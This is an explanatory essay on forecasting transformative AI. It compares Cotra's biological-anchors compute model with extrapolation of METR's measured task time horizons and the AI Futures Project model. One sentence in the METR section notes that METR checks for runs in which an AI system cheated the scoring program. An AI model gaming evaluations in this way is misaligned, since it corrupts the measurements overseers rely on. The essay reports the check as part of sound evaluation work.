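# Biological anchors and AI timelines after direct evidence of capability trends

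## How brain comparisons are turned into a forecast date

Biological anchors are estimates of the computation needed for human-level artificial intelligence (AI), based on the human brain, a human lifetime, the genome or evolution. Forecasters use them to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. They first estimate how much computation went into natural intelligence, as a rough guide to how much an AI developer would need. Then they use trends in the computer industry to estimate when a developer could afford that much. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft of over 200 pages written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. Most people call it the Bio Anchors report.

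In 2020, forecasters had little to work with besides comparisons to the brain. OpenAI's GPT-3, the strongest language model at the time, wrote fluent prose, but Cotra judged it much less useful than a person for virtually any job done with language, and there was no agreed way to measure how far it fell short. Forecasters used the brain as a substitute because it was the one working example of general intelligence. Direct measurements of AI capability now exist. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and forecasters can extend that trend to estimate a date without comparing AI to the brain. How much the brain comparison can still add depends on its inputs, and much of that input doesn't come from biology.

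### The event and the units

Cotra set out to forecast when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), Epoch AI's visual guide to her report, explains that she looked for a single trained model that would have at least that effect if many copies of it ran at once. She measured the effect by economic growth, which would speed up about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She pictured two kinds of model that could do this. One would replace people in a wide range of jobs. The other would be something like an automated scientist, fast enough to bring forward technologies that would themselves raise growth.

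*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the more familiar term, is defined by ability instead of effect. It means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about how much "nearly all" covers, so a date for AGI is hard to interpret without the forecaster's definition. Transformative AI and AGI could arrive at different times, since an automated scientist that couldn't run a classroom might count as transformative without being AGI.

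The method measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the total used to train a model, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. Because the amounts vary so widely, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the computer game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP, the most of any training run in 2019. Cotra's central estimates for training transformative AI range from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

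Raw FLOP understates progress because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation to reach the same level of performance. This reduction is called *algorithmic progress*. *Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. For example, a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of 2020 has used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. The *compute requirement* is the level of effective compute at which transformative AI becomes trainable. Nobody can observe it in advance, and the anchors are attempts to estimate it.

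### How much computation a brain does

Cotra took her figure for the brain from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does.

Carlsmith relies most on an approach that adds up the computation needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms, chiefly the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each handles somewhere between 0.1 and 2 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the brain's mechanisms require roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the range Carlsmith finds plausible.

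He also scaled up to the whole brain from parts whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina. He gave this method less weight, because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain and nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does. He derived an upper bound from the brain's energy budget and Landauer's principle, which sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit of information. He only sketched the last approach, which starts from the amount of communication inside the brain.

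Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's abilities, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He acknowledges that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low numbers. His figure counts only operations and assumes that memory and data transfer impose no limits, though they are often the bottleneck. It is also an estimate of how much computation would be enough, so a more efficient design than the brain's might need less.

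If matching the brain only required running a program at that speed, existing hardware could already have done it in 2020. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached some 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had focused on when hardware would equal the brain, and the usual objection was that hardware does nothing without software. Machine learning produces the software through training, which takes far more computation than running the trained model. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. Cotra's project was to estimate the computation needed for training.

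### From running a model to training one

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which she raised tenfold, to 10¹⁶, to allow for AI designs being less efficient than the brain's. Strictly, her unit is FLOP per *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). Running a model faster therefore does not increase its measured size.

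The cost of training is then a product:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's computation per subjective second. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds of experience that go into one training example. The bracketed term is the number of training examples, which grows with P, the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values).

Cotra based her estimate of P on the networks of the day, which performed about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran through an input. She reckoned that a model working at human speed would have to do this 0.1 to 10 times a second, since people speak about two and a half words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second could therefore have from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in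 a human brain. For K and α she used about 1,700 and 0.8, from theory and experiments on how the amount of data a network needs grows with its size.

With those central values, the number of examples is 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, roughly two for every parameter. If each example takes one subjective second, training requires 10¹⁶ × 6 × 10¹⁴ × 1 = 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, tens of millions of times as much as the AlphaStar run used. Training requires 6 × 10³³ FLOP at 1,000 seconds per example, and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP at one subjective year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds).

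These products are somewhat higher than the medians Cotra reports. Her short-horizon case has a median horizon of 32 seconds, for which the formula gives 2 × 10³² FLOP, but her stated median is about 10³¹. The gap is probably due to her use of wide probability distributions for the inputs instead of single values. Summaries of the report also give different figures. Scott Alexander's 2022 walkthrough rounds the parameter count up to 10¹⁵ and arrives at 10³⁰ FLOP times H, while Epoch AI centres the short-horizon case on 10³². A factor of ten or twenty is small in a forecast whose anchors lie thirteen orders of magnitude apart.

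The brain estimate enters the formula through both F and P, because Cotra ties the number of parameters to the model's computation. A model ten times the size takes about 60 times as much computation to train. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude, so the resulting range for training computation spans about seven.

Cotra also applied the formula to a less ambitious goal, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that this would take a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters, running at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour. Training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. (Her printed calculation raises 10¹¹ to the power 0.8, but only raising 3 × 10⁹ to that power gives this total.) She wasn't surprised that nobody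 had built such a model at that price.

### Effective horizon length

Cotra was less sure of H, the effective horizon length, than of any other input. She defined it as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The effect of a change shows almost immediately when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take years to show when it is learning to run a company. She considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

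Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the fact that standard training methods learn much less efficiently than people do. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, a game that professionals master in a few years. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubted that researchers could write such a good learning algorithm by hand. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called *meta-learning*. Evolution did something similar with animals, with feedback coming once a generation, after months or years. She took that interval as the "naive" default for the horizon length.

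Cotra lists several ways to avoid training on long horizons. People can reward individual steps that they expect to help later. A long decision may break up into short pieces of reasoning that a model can learn separately. A skill learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. Or the long-range part of a task may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota system won matches of about twenty minutes with a training horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra expected researchers to get better at such methods, making horizons of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She noted that a more accurate model would shift probability toward shorter horizons over time, which hers did not do.

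A toy calculation in the report illustrates how much the training compute depends on the mix of short and long behaviours. Suppose that a fraction q of the training examples goes to the shortest behaviours, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to about 32 years. The overall effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, a difference that multiplies the training compute by more than 100,000. Nobody in 2020 had evidence that could distinguish between those two values of q.

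Effective horizon length is an assumption about training, whereas METR's *time horizon* measures a finished AI system's performance by the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model trained on very short examples may therefore still complete tasks that take people hours. Scott Alexander does not address this possibility in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), where he takes METR's results to rule out the shortest of Cotra's horizons.

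### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the range of horizons into three bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, which gave her three "neural network" anchors. She added three other anchors that use biology in different ways.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times as much as the AlphaStar training run. Cotra did not believe that a transformative model could be trained with so little computation. AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime (for GPT-3, about a hundred lifetimes of reading), and evolution may have built a good deal into infants' brains before birth. She also cited an informal comparison by Paul Christiano, an adviser to the project, who found that human artefacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture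 as their natural counterparts. She moved the median up by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Even then, the lifetime anchor left a sizeable chance that a company could have trained transformative AI in 2019 for a few million dollars. Cotra treated the fact that no company had done so as evidence against low compute requirements. Across all the anchors, she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, discounted those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP on a sliding scale, and did not discount higher ones. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and barely changed the other anchors.

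Under the genome anchor, the model still runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact recipes for brains rather than the much larger space of possible brains. Fewer parameters mean fewer training examples, though each lasts between 1 and 32 subjective years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact, since it would mean cutting the parameters of an ordinary network by a factor of over a million. Mice also have genomes about as large as ours, so the anchor implies that a mouse-level model that learns video games quickly would have cost just over $2 million, and she thought somebody would have made one already. She found the anchor more appealing as a guess at how many of a model's training examples need to be long.

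For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. Neurons appeared about 600 million years (roughly 10¹⁶ seconds) ago. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she estimated at 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ of these creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 figure of 10⁴⁵ for this anchor does not match Cotra's report. Critics have reached figures of that size by adding the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, but Cotra counted only nervous systems.

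The table sets out all six with the weights from the report. Medians assume the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What comes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain over 32 years | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | Brain's computation per second | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's computation per second; size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
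| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 1.7 weeks) | Brain's computation per second | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (1.7 weeks to 32 years) | Brain's computation per second; time between generations | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Nothing | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

Epoch AI swaps the report's short-horizon and long-horizon weights, listing 15% for short and 20% for long, so secondhand accounts sometimes make the report look more conservative than it is.

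Cotra reached these numbers by starting with the largest anchor. She first put 90% on the evolution anchor's compute, or less, being enough. Her main reason was that machine learning had already matched some of evolution's products, such as object recognition, with a tiny fraction of the compute. By her count, the whole AlphaStar run used less than a second of evolution's compute. She then put 80% on the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, being enough, while granting that a reasonable person might say one third. After she had weighed the smaller anchors one by one, the long-horizon and evolution anchors received the remaining probability. Added from the smallest anchor upwards, the weights pass 50% within the medium-horizon band, so the median of the combined distribution is near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

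The three neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, take little from the brain beyond its speed. The amount of training data comes from experiments on neural networks, and the horizon comes mostly from judgement. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that these anchors correspond to no process in nature, and that it would be more accurate to say they estimate the compute needed to train a model as good as a brain.

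### When developers could pay for it

A requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP does not by itself give a date. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, put the 2021 cost of such a training run at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra forecast how three things would change between 2025 and 2100.

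Cotra assumed that hardware would get cheaper, with the price of a FLOP halving about every two and a half years and leveling off once it had fallen by a factor of a million.

Cotra also expects developers to spend more on training over time. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* reports that she projects $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, doubling every two years until 2040. After that, spending grows with the economy, at about 3% a year, and is capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP. She set the cap with the Manhattan Project and similar national efforts in mind.

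The third trend is algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image classifiers from successive years. They found that by 2019 researchers could match the 2012 system AlexNet with about 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she reasoned that researchers could tune their methods directly to a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but could not do that for a transformative model that did not yet exist. She varied the pace and the maximum total improvement by anchor. For the lifetime anchor, the computation required halves every three and a half years and can fall by only two more orders of magnitude. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

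A rough calculation, much cruder than Cotra's own model, shows how the anchors and trends produce a date. It ignores her limits on how far prices and algorithms can improve. It starts from her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and assumes that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two and a half years. In 2025 a billion dollars then buys about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and rising spending together multiply that by about 2.5 a year, to around 10³³ in 2040. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy, and effective compute rises by a factor of about 1.8 a year. It passes the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP around 2035, the medium-horizon median in the mid-2040s and the long-horizon median around 2060.

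Each extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement delays the forecast date by about two and a half years before 2040 and by about four years afterwards. Forecasters can therefore be very uncertain about the brain and still narrow the date to a particular part of the century. This holds only while effective compute grows at the assumed rate.

The date therefore rests on two inputs. One is the compute requirement, which Cotra estimated from biology with help from machine learning. The other is the growth of effective compute, which she extrapolated from industry trends without using biology. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the model with the results of a forecasting tournament, divides the model the same way. A forecaster can reject either input and keep the other. The division is slightly less clear in Cotra's report, because she treats algorithmic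 progress as a fall in the requirement. Others treat it as a rise in effective compute, which leads to the same year.

### What the dates refer to

The model gave roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* restated these figures in 2022 and added that they had been close to Cotra's overall view when she built the model. Other accounts differ by a few years. Epoch AI lists 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with the median in 2052, which it says Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Karnofsky gives more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. The curve cannot reach 90% by 2100, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before then if even the evolution anchor was too low. When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that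 the particular estimates were "very much in flux", since she had put most of her effort into the structure.

Cotra's dates are estimates of when some developer could afford to train a transformative model by brute force, not of when transformative AI will arrive. Brute force here means one enormous training run with methods like those of 2020, made steadily more efficient. Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound" on the date of arrival, because somebody may find a cheaper route first. For instance, developers might combine many specialised systems, or use the profits and research help from weaker AI to get to the large training run sooner.

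The bound is soft because the brute-force route could also take longer than it takes for the computation to become affordable. Karnofsky points out that a developer that can pay for the computation still has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a model an enormous number of attempts at something like original science, which may be prohibitively hard to arrange. Cotra expected these obstacles to matter most early on and cheaper routes to matter most later. She said the model was likely to give too high a probability of transformative AI in the next few years and too low a probability for dates more than fifty years away.

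## The case for extrapolating measured capabilities instead

Cotra could estimate the growth of effective compute from industry trends, but she had to use biology to estimate the compute requirement. By 2025 some forecasters thought they had a better source for the requirement. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes the case most directly. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post introducing its latest forecasting model, the group writes that forecasters now have "better evidence regarding the AGI effective compute requirement than comparisons to the human brain". By this it means the performance of AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

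The group doesn't think the older method was foolish. It credits Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, with brain-based forecasts that have held up well next to what their contemporaries would probably have said. Its argument for replacing the anchors has four premises:

1. Forecasters can only get from an anchor to the compute requirement through a long chain of uncertain conversions.
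2. A capability trend measures AI systems themselves.
3. The trend is regular enough to extend.
4. Forecasters can name the level on the trend that counts as the goal.

Cotra estimated training compute through a chain of steps, from signals at synapses to a guessed horizon length, and errors in those steps compound. Uncertainty about the brain and uncertainty about the horizon can each change the estimate by about seven orders of magnitude.

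A forecaster who starts from benchmark scores needs none of these conversions. They still have to judge what a score on test tasks implies about real work, but they can compare that judgement with systems already in use. The harder questions are whether the trend is regular enough to extend and whether anyone can identify the point on it that corresponds to transformative AI. A later section covers both.

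### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI Futures Project considers METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions answered correctly, and an outsider can infer little from that about what the system could do at work. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

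The tasks come from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of shorter tasks that METR wrote. There are more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is correct. Each also has to be one coherent piece of work, something like debugging a complex system where every fix exposes a new fault. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do it in an hour.

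METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which publishes its current measurements, describes how METR estimates the time humans need for each task. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses expert estimates for them.

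METR then runs the AI system on every task six times and looks for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve, here sloping downwards) to them. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For instance, with h at two hours and β at 1, the system succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then half an hour. METR publishes both figures.

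METR (2026) describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not the length of time an AI can work unsupervised, because AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% is an average across tasks, so a system may succeed consistently on some tasks near that length and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

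The AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* gives a reason why the length of a task works as a guide to its difficulty for an AI. On tasks beyond an AI's horizon, people's scores keep rising as they get more time, while the AI's scores level off.

METR's 2025 paper put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models, at around 50 minutes, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It sees no use in fitting an S-curve that flattens out, since growth has shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

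This regularity is the main evidence that the trend can be extended. METR has since found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there start from different levels. The AI Futures Project relies on a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The series began in 2019, so in 2025 this rule supports extrapolating to the early 2030s. The group writes that it would not confidently extend the trend for thirty years.

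### From a trend to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the date at which they reach some target is

date = today + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this calculation shortly after GPT-5 came out, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. He guessed that it would double every 170 days for the next two years or so. His target was a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, because he thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially at about that point. He concluded that the target was four years away.

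If the horizon doubles every 170 days, it doubles 8.6 times in four years and grows nearly 400-fold. If a month of work is about 167 hours, Greenblatt's answer implies that he started from an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. He also expected a 50% horizon of two weeks, or 80 working hours, around the start of 2028. That forecast is easier to check because METR published the starting value, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Growing from there to 80 hours takes log₂(80/2.28), or 5.1 doublings, which at 170 days each end in the last week of December 2027.

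This estimate is from 2025. Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) he writes that he now expects it to be a good deal faster. In his 2025 post, he gave perhaps a 25% chance of reaching the one-month target by the start of 2028, since that would require doublings every 96 days. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

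Errors in the target or the current horizon change the formula's date relatively little. A target ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, or about a year and a half at Greenblatt's rate, whereas a tenfold error in Cotra's compute requirement moved her date by two and a half to four years. METR puts the historical margin of error for the current horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, which shifts the date by one doubling time, or less than six months. Errors in the doubling time matter more because they apply to every doubling. Greenblatt's 8.6 doublings would take 4.9 years at 210 days each and 2.1 years at 89 days.

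Extrapolating the trend also gives only the date when AI reaches the target task length. Greenblatt thought full automation of research engineering would come about two years after AI could do one-month tasks, and automation of all AI research between three months and a year and a half after that. Simply adding these to his four years gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033, but more than a third of that wait is based on judgement instead of measurement. He put a 15% chance on fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. He also wasn't very confident about extending the trend for four years, because growth in computation would probably start to slow towards the end of that period and horizons might by then be growing faster than exponentially.

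Forecasters who extrapolate a trend can at least find out quickly when they are wrong. When a member of METR's staff made the 2026 forecasts discussed in the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. At a little less than two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the writer thought the software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

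The anchors offered no comparable check, because comparing a model to a brain gives an endpoint with few measurable steps on the way. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had been unsure what her framework implied about near-term progress. To illustrate the problem, she asked how good at coding a mouse would be if people had bred mice for coding over millennia.

### How the AI Futures Model uses the trend

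Greenblatt's calculation takes the doubling time as given, so it can't represent what would happen if developers ran short of chips or if AI systems took over much of the research. The AI Futures Project's model addresses this by plotting the horizon against the logarithm of effective compute instead of the calendar date, as Eli Lifland, one of its builders, explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Horizons then grow only as fast as the inputs to AI progress do.

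The goal is an *automated coder*, an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI developer. The group finds its compute requirement in three steps, which one of the builders sets out in the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same post on another site:

1. It estimates how effective compute would grow with only human researchers, and uses this to turn METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute.
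2. It extends that trend until the horizon reaches the length it thinks an automated coder would need.
3. It reads off the effective compute at that point, which is the compute requirement.

Measured trends can be used to estimate a compute requirement without any facts about neurons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that effective compute grows tenfold a year and time horizons double twice a year. Each doubling then requires half an order of magnitude more effective compute. If an automated coder is ten doublings away, it would require five orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's best models.

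The rest of the model descends from Cotra's and still estimates when effective compute will reach a required level. Two intermediate models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, took the required level from biological anchors and added the effect of AI systems automating AI research. The AI Futures Project kept that addition but replaced the anchors. The builder who described the three steps says that the model uses the time horizon only to set the required level, and that Bio Anchors could supply it instead. He wanted to include other methods for robustness but ran out of time.

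With the trend expressed in effective compute, the group can add three things that a straight line over calendar time leaves out.

Developers cannot keep increasing their spending on chips and their research staff at recent rates into the 2030s. Lifland expects growth in both to slow within a few years unless AI has automated a good deal of work by then. That would slow the growth of effective compute and of time horizons.

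**Automation of AI research.** As AI systems take over coding, researchers can run experiments faster, which improves algorithms and raises effective compute. A reader who discussed the model with its builders summarised this part in an equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

S is software efficiency, the performance developers get from each unit of training computation. R is research effort, which depends on coding labour, computation for experiments and how well researchers choose those experiments. This β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easier ones, and is unrelated to the slope of METR's curve. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, R / S^β. If β is 1, then after a tenfold gain in efficiency researchers need ten times the effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

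The model behind *AI 2027* left out these diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the speed of research would double the growth rate of software efficiency indefinitely. The group corrected this in the new version.

**Faster-than-exponential growth.** The group defines an AI's horizon as the task length such that hiring a person is better for much longer tasks and using the AI is better for much shorter ones. It expects that some AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Lifland also argues that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many new skills, while an AI that could manage a hundred-year project would already have most of the skills needed for a five-hundred-year one. He puts the probability of faster-than-exponential growth at about 90%.

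The model represents this by having each doubling take a fixed fraction, r, of the orders of magnitude of effective compute that the previous doubling took, so n doublings take (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) times as much as the first. The earlier model set r to 0.9. Suppose that effective compute grows by a constant factor each year and that the first doubling takes 170 days. Greenblatt's 8.6 doublings would then take 2.8 years, instead of four under plain exponential growth, and the horizon would become infinite after 4.7 years. If r were 0.99, the doublings would take almost four years, and the horizon would not become infinite for more than 46 years.

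The choice of r also determines how much the target horizon affects the forecast. Lifland estimates that an automated coder needs a horizon of roughly 125 years of human work. One commenter called this "complete overkill", and another of the builders agreed and uses a lower figure. Raising the target from one month to 125 years, a factor of 1,500, delays the forecast date by nearly five years on a plain exponential with 170-day doublings, but by about 15 months with r at 0.9.

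Lifland thinks the two biggest weaknesses of the approach are the shape of the curve and the level that counts as an automated coder. He chose the shape mainly by judging how hard various jumps in task length would be, with some weight on fitting past data. He still thinks forecasters agree more about how to extend METR's trend and what its levels mean than they did about any earlier measure.

In December 2025, using settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, the model gave a median date of 2029 for an automated coder. He moved his own median to 2030 to be cautious. Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo calls METR's trend the best single source of evidence but is "quite nervous" about relying on it so much. When he switched his settings to plain exponential growth, the date moved to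 2034. When he also assumed the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, it moved back to 2030.

These dates depend less on measurement than the group's slogan about better evidence might suggest. Between *AI 2027* and the December model, the median forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, and the group attributes more of that shift to changes in the model than to new data. In its breakdown of a five-year difference, about two years come from a smaller effect of automated research, one from slower growth in computation and staff, one from the need for computation to run experiments, and about one from new parameter estimates. METR's trend gives the forecast a measured starting point and direction, but forecasts of later milestones depend more on how forecasters think AI research works.

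### Cotra's own revision in 2022

Cotra revised her forecast well before METR had a trend to extrapolate. In a 2022 update, she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that this change implied that what she had seen and thought about since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it does not.

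The first reason she listed was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly build the more capable kind she had pictured earlier. If human researchers were ten years from building an automated scientist, AI developers working ten times as fast would need one year. A model that only has to do AI research could also be smaller.

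One commenter replied that this assumes human labour limits AI research, when many experiments are limited by computation. The AI Futures Project later added that constraint to its model, and this change accounts for one of the five years in its revision.

The lower bar also weakened Cotra's case for long training horizons, which rested on the need to train a model to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that this kind of training had come to require less compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. Existing code is plentiful and programmers get quick feedback, so a model could learn to code and speed up AI research without being an efficient learner.

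She therefore gave explicit weight to a new anchor, "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. A language model needs about one subjective second per training example, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor, so training takes about one-thirtieth of the computation. She expected developers to add other kinds of training, but on far less data.

Several smaller changes also moved Cotra's forecast earlier. She concluded that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. She also thought that profitable AI products would attract more investment in research than she had assumed in her trendlines, and that AI systems might automate some of that research before they became transformative.

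Most of Cotra's revision came from rethinking what the compute was required for, with observed progress playing a smaller part. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already given that an 80% probability, so the news raised her confidence only modestly. AI systems had also done better on some benchmarks than professional forecasters predicted. Cotra counted this in favour of earlier dates but said she had not followed particular capabilities closely and was unsure how much it should move her. Her revision supports the case for replacing the anchors, because it shows how easily their answer could shift without any new fact about brains, but it is not an example of a forecaster following a capability trend.

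A commenter on Cotra's update pressed her to go further. They disagreed about Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. DeepMind had used it to show that developers were training models that were too large on too little data, and that a smaller model trained on more data did better with the same computation. Cotra had set the size of her hypothetical AI model by comparison with the brain. The finding implied that a model of that size needed more data than she had assumed, so she counted it as a reason to expect transformative AI later.

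The commenter thought this was backwards. Developers had just learned how to get more performance from the same computation, and they could still use the old training method, so the discovery should only make the date earlier. Another participant explained that the two conclusions follow from different assumptions about the goal. Needing more data per parameter increases the computation required to train a model of a given size in the best way, but a better training method reduces the computation required to reach a given level of performance.

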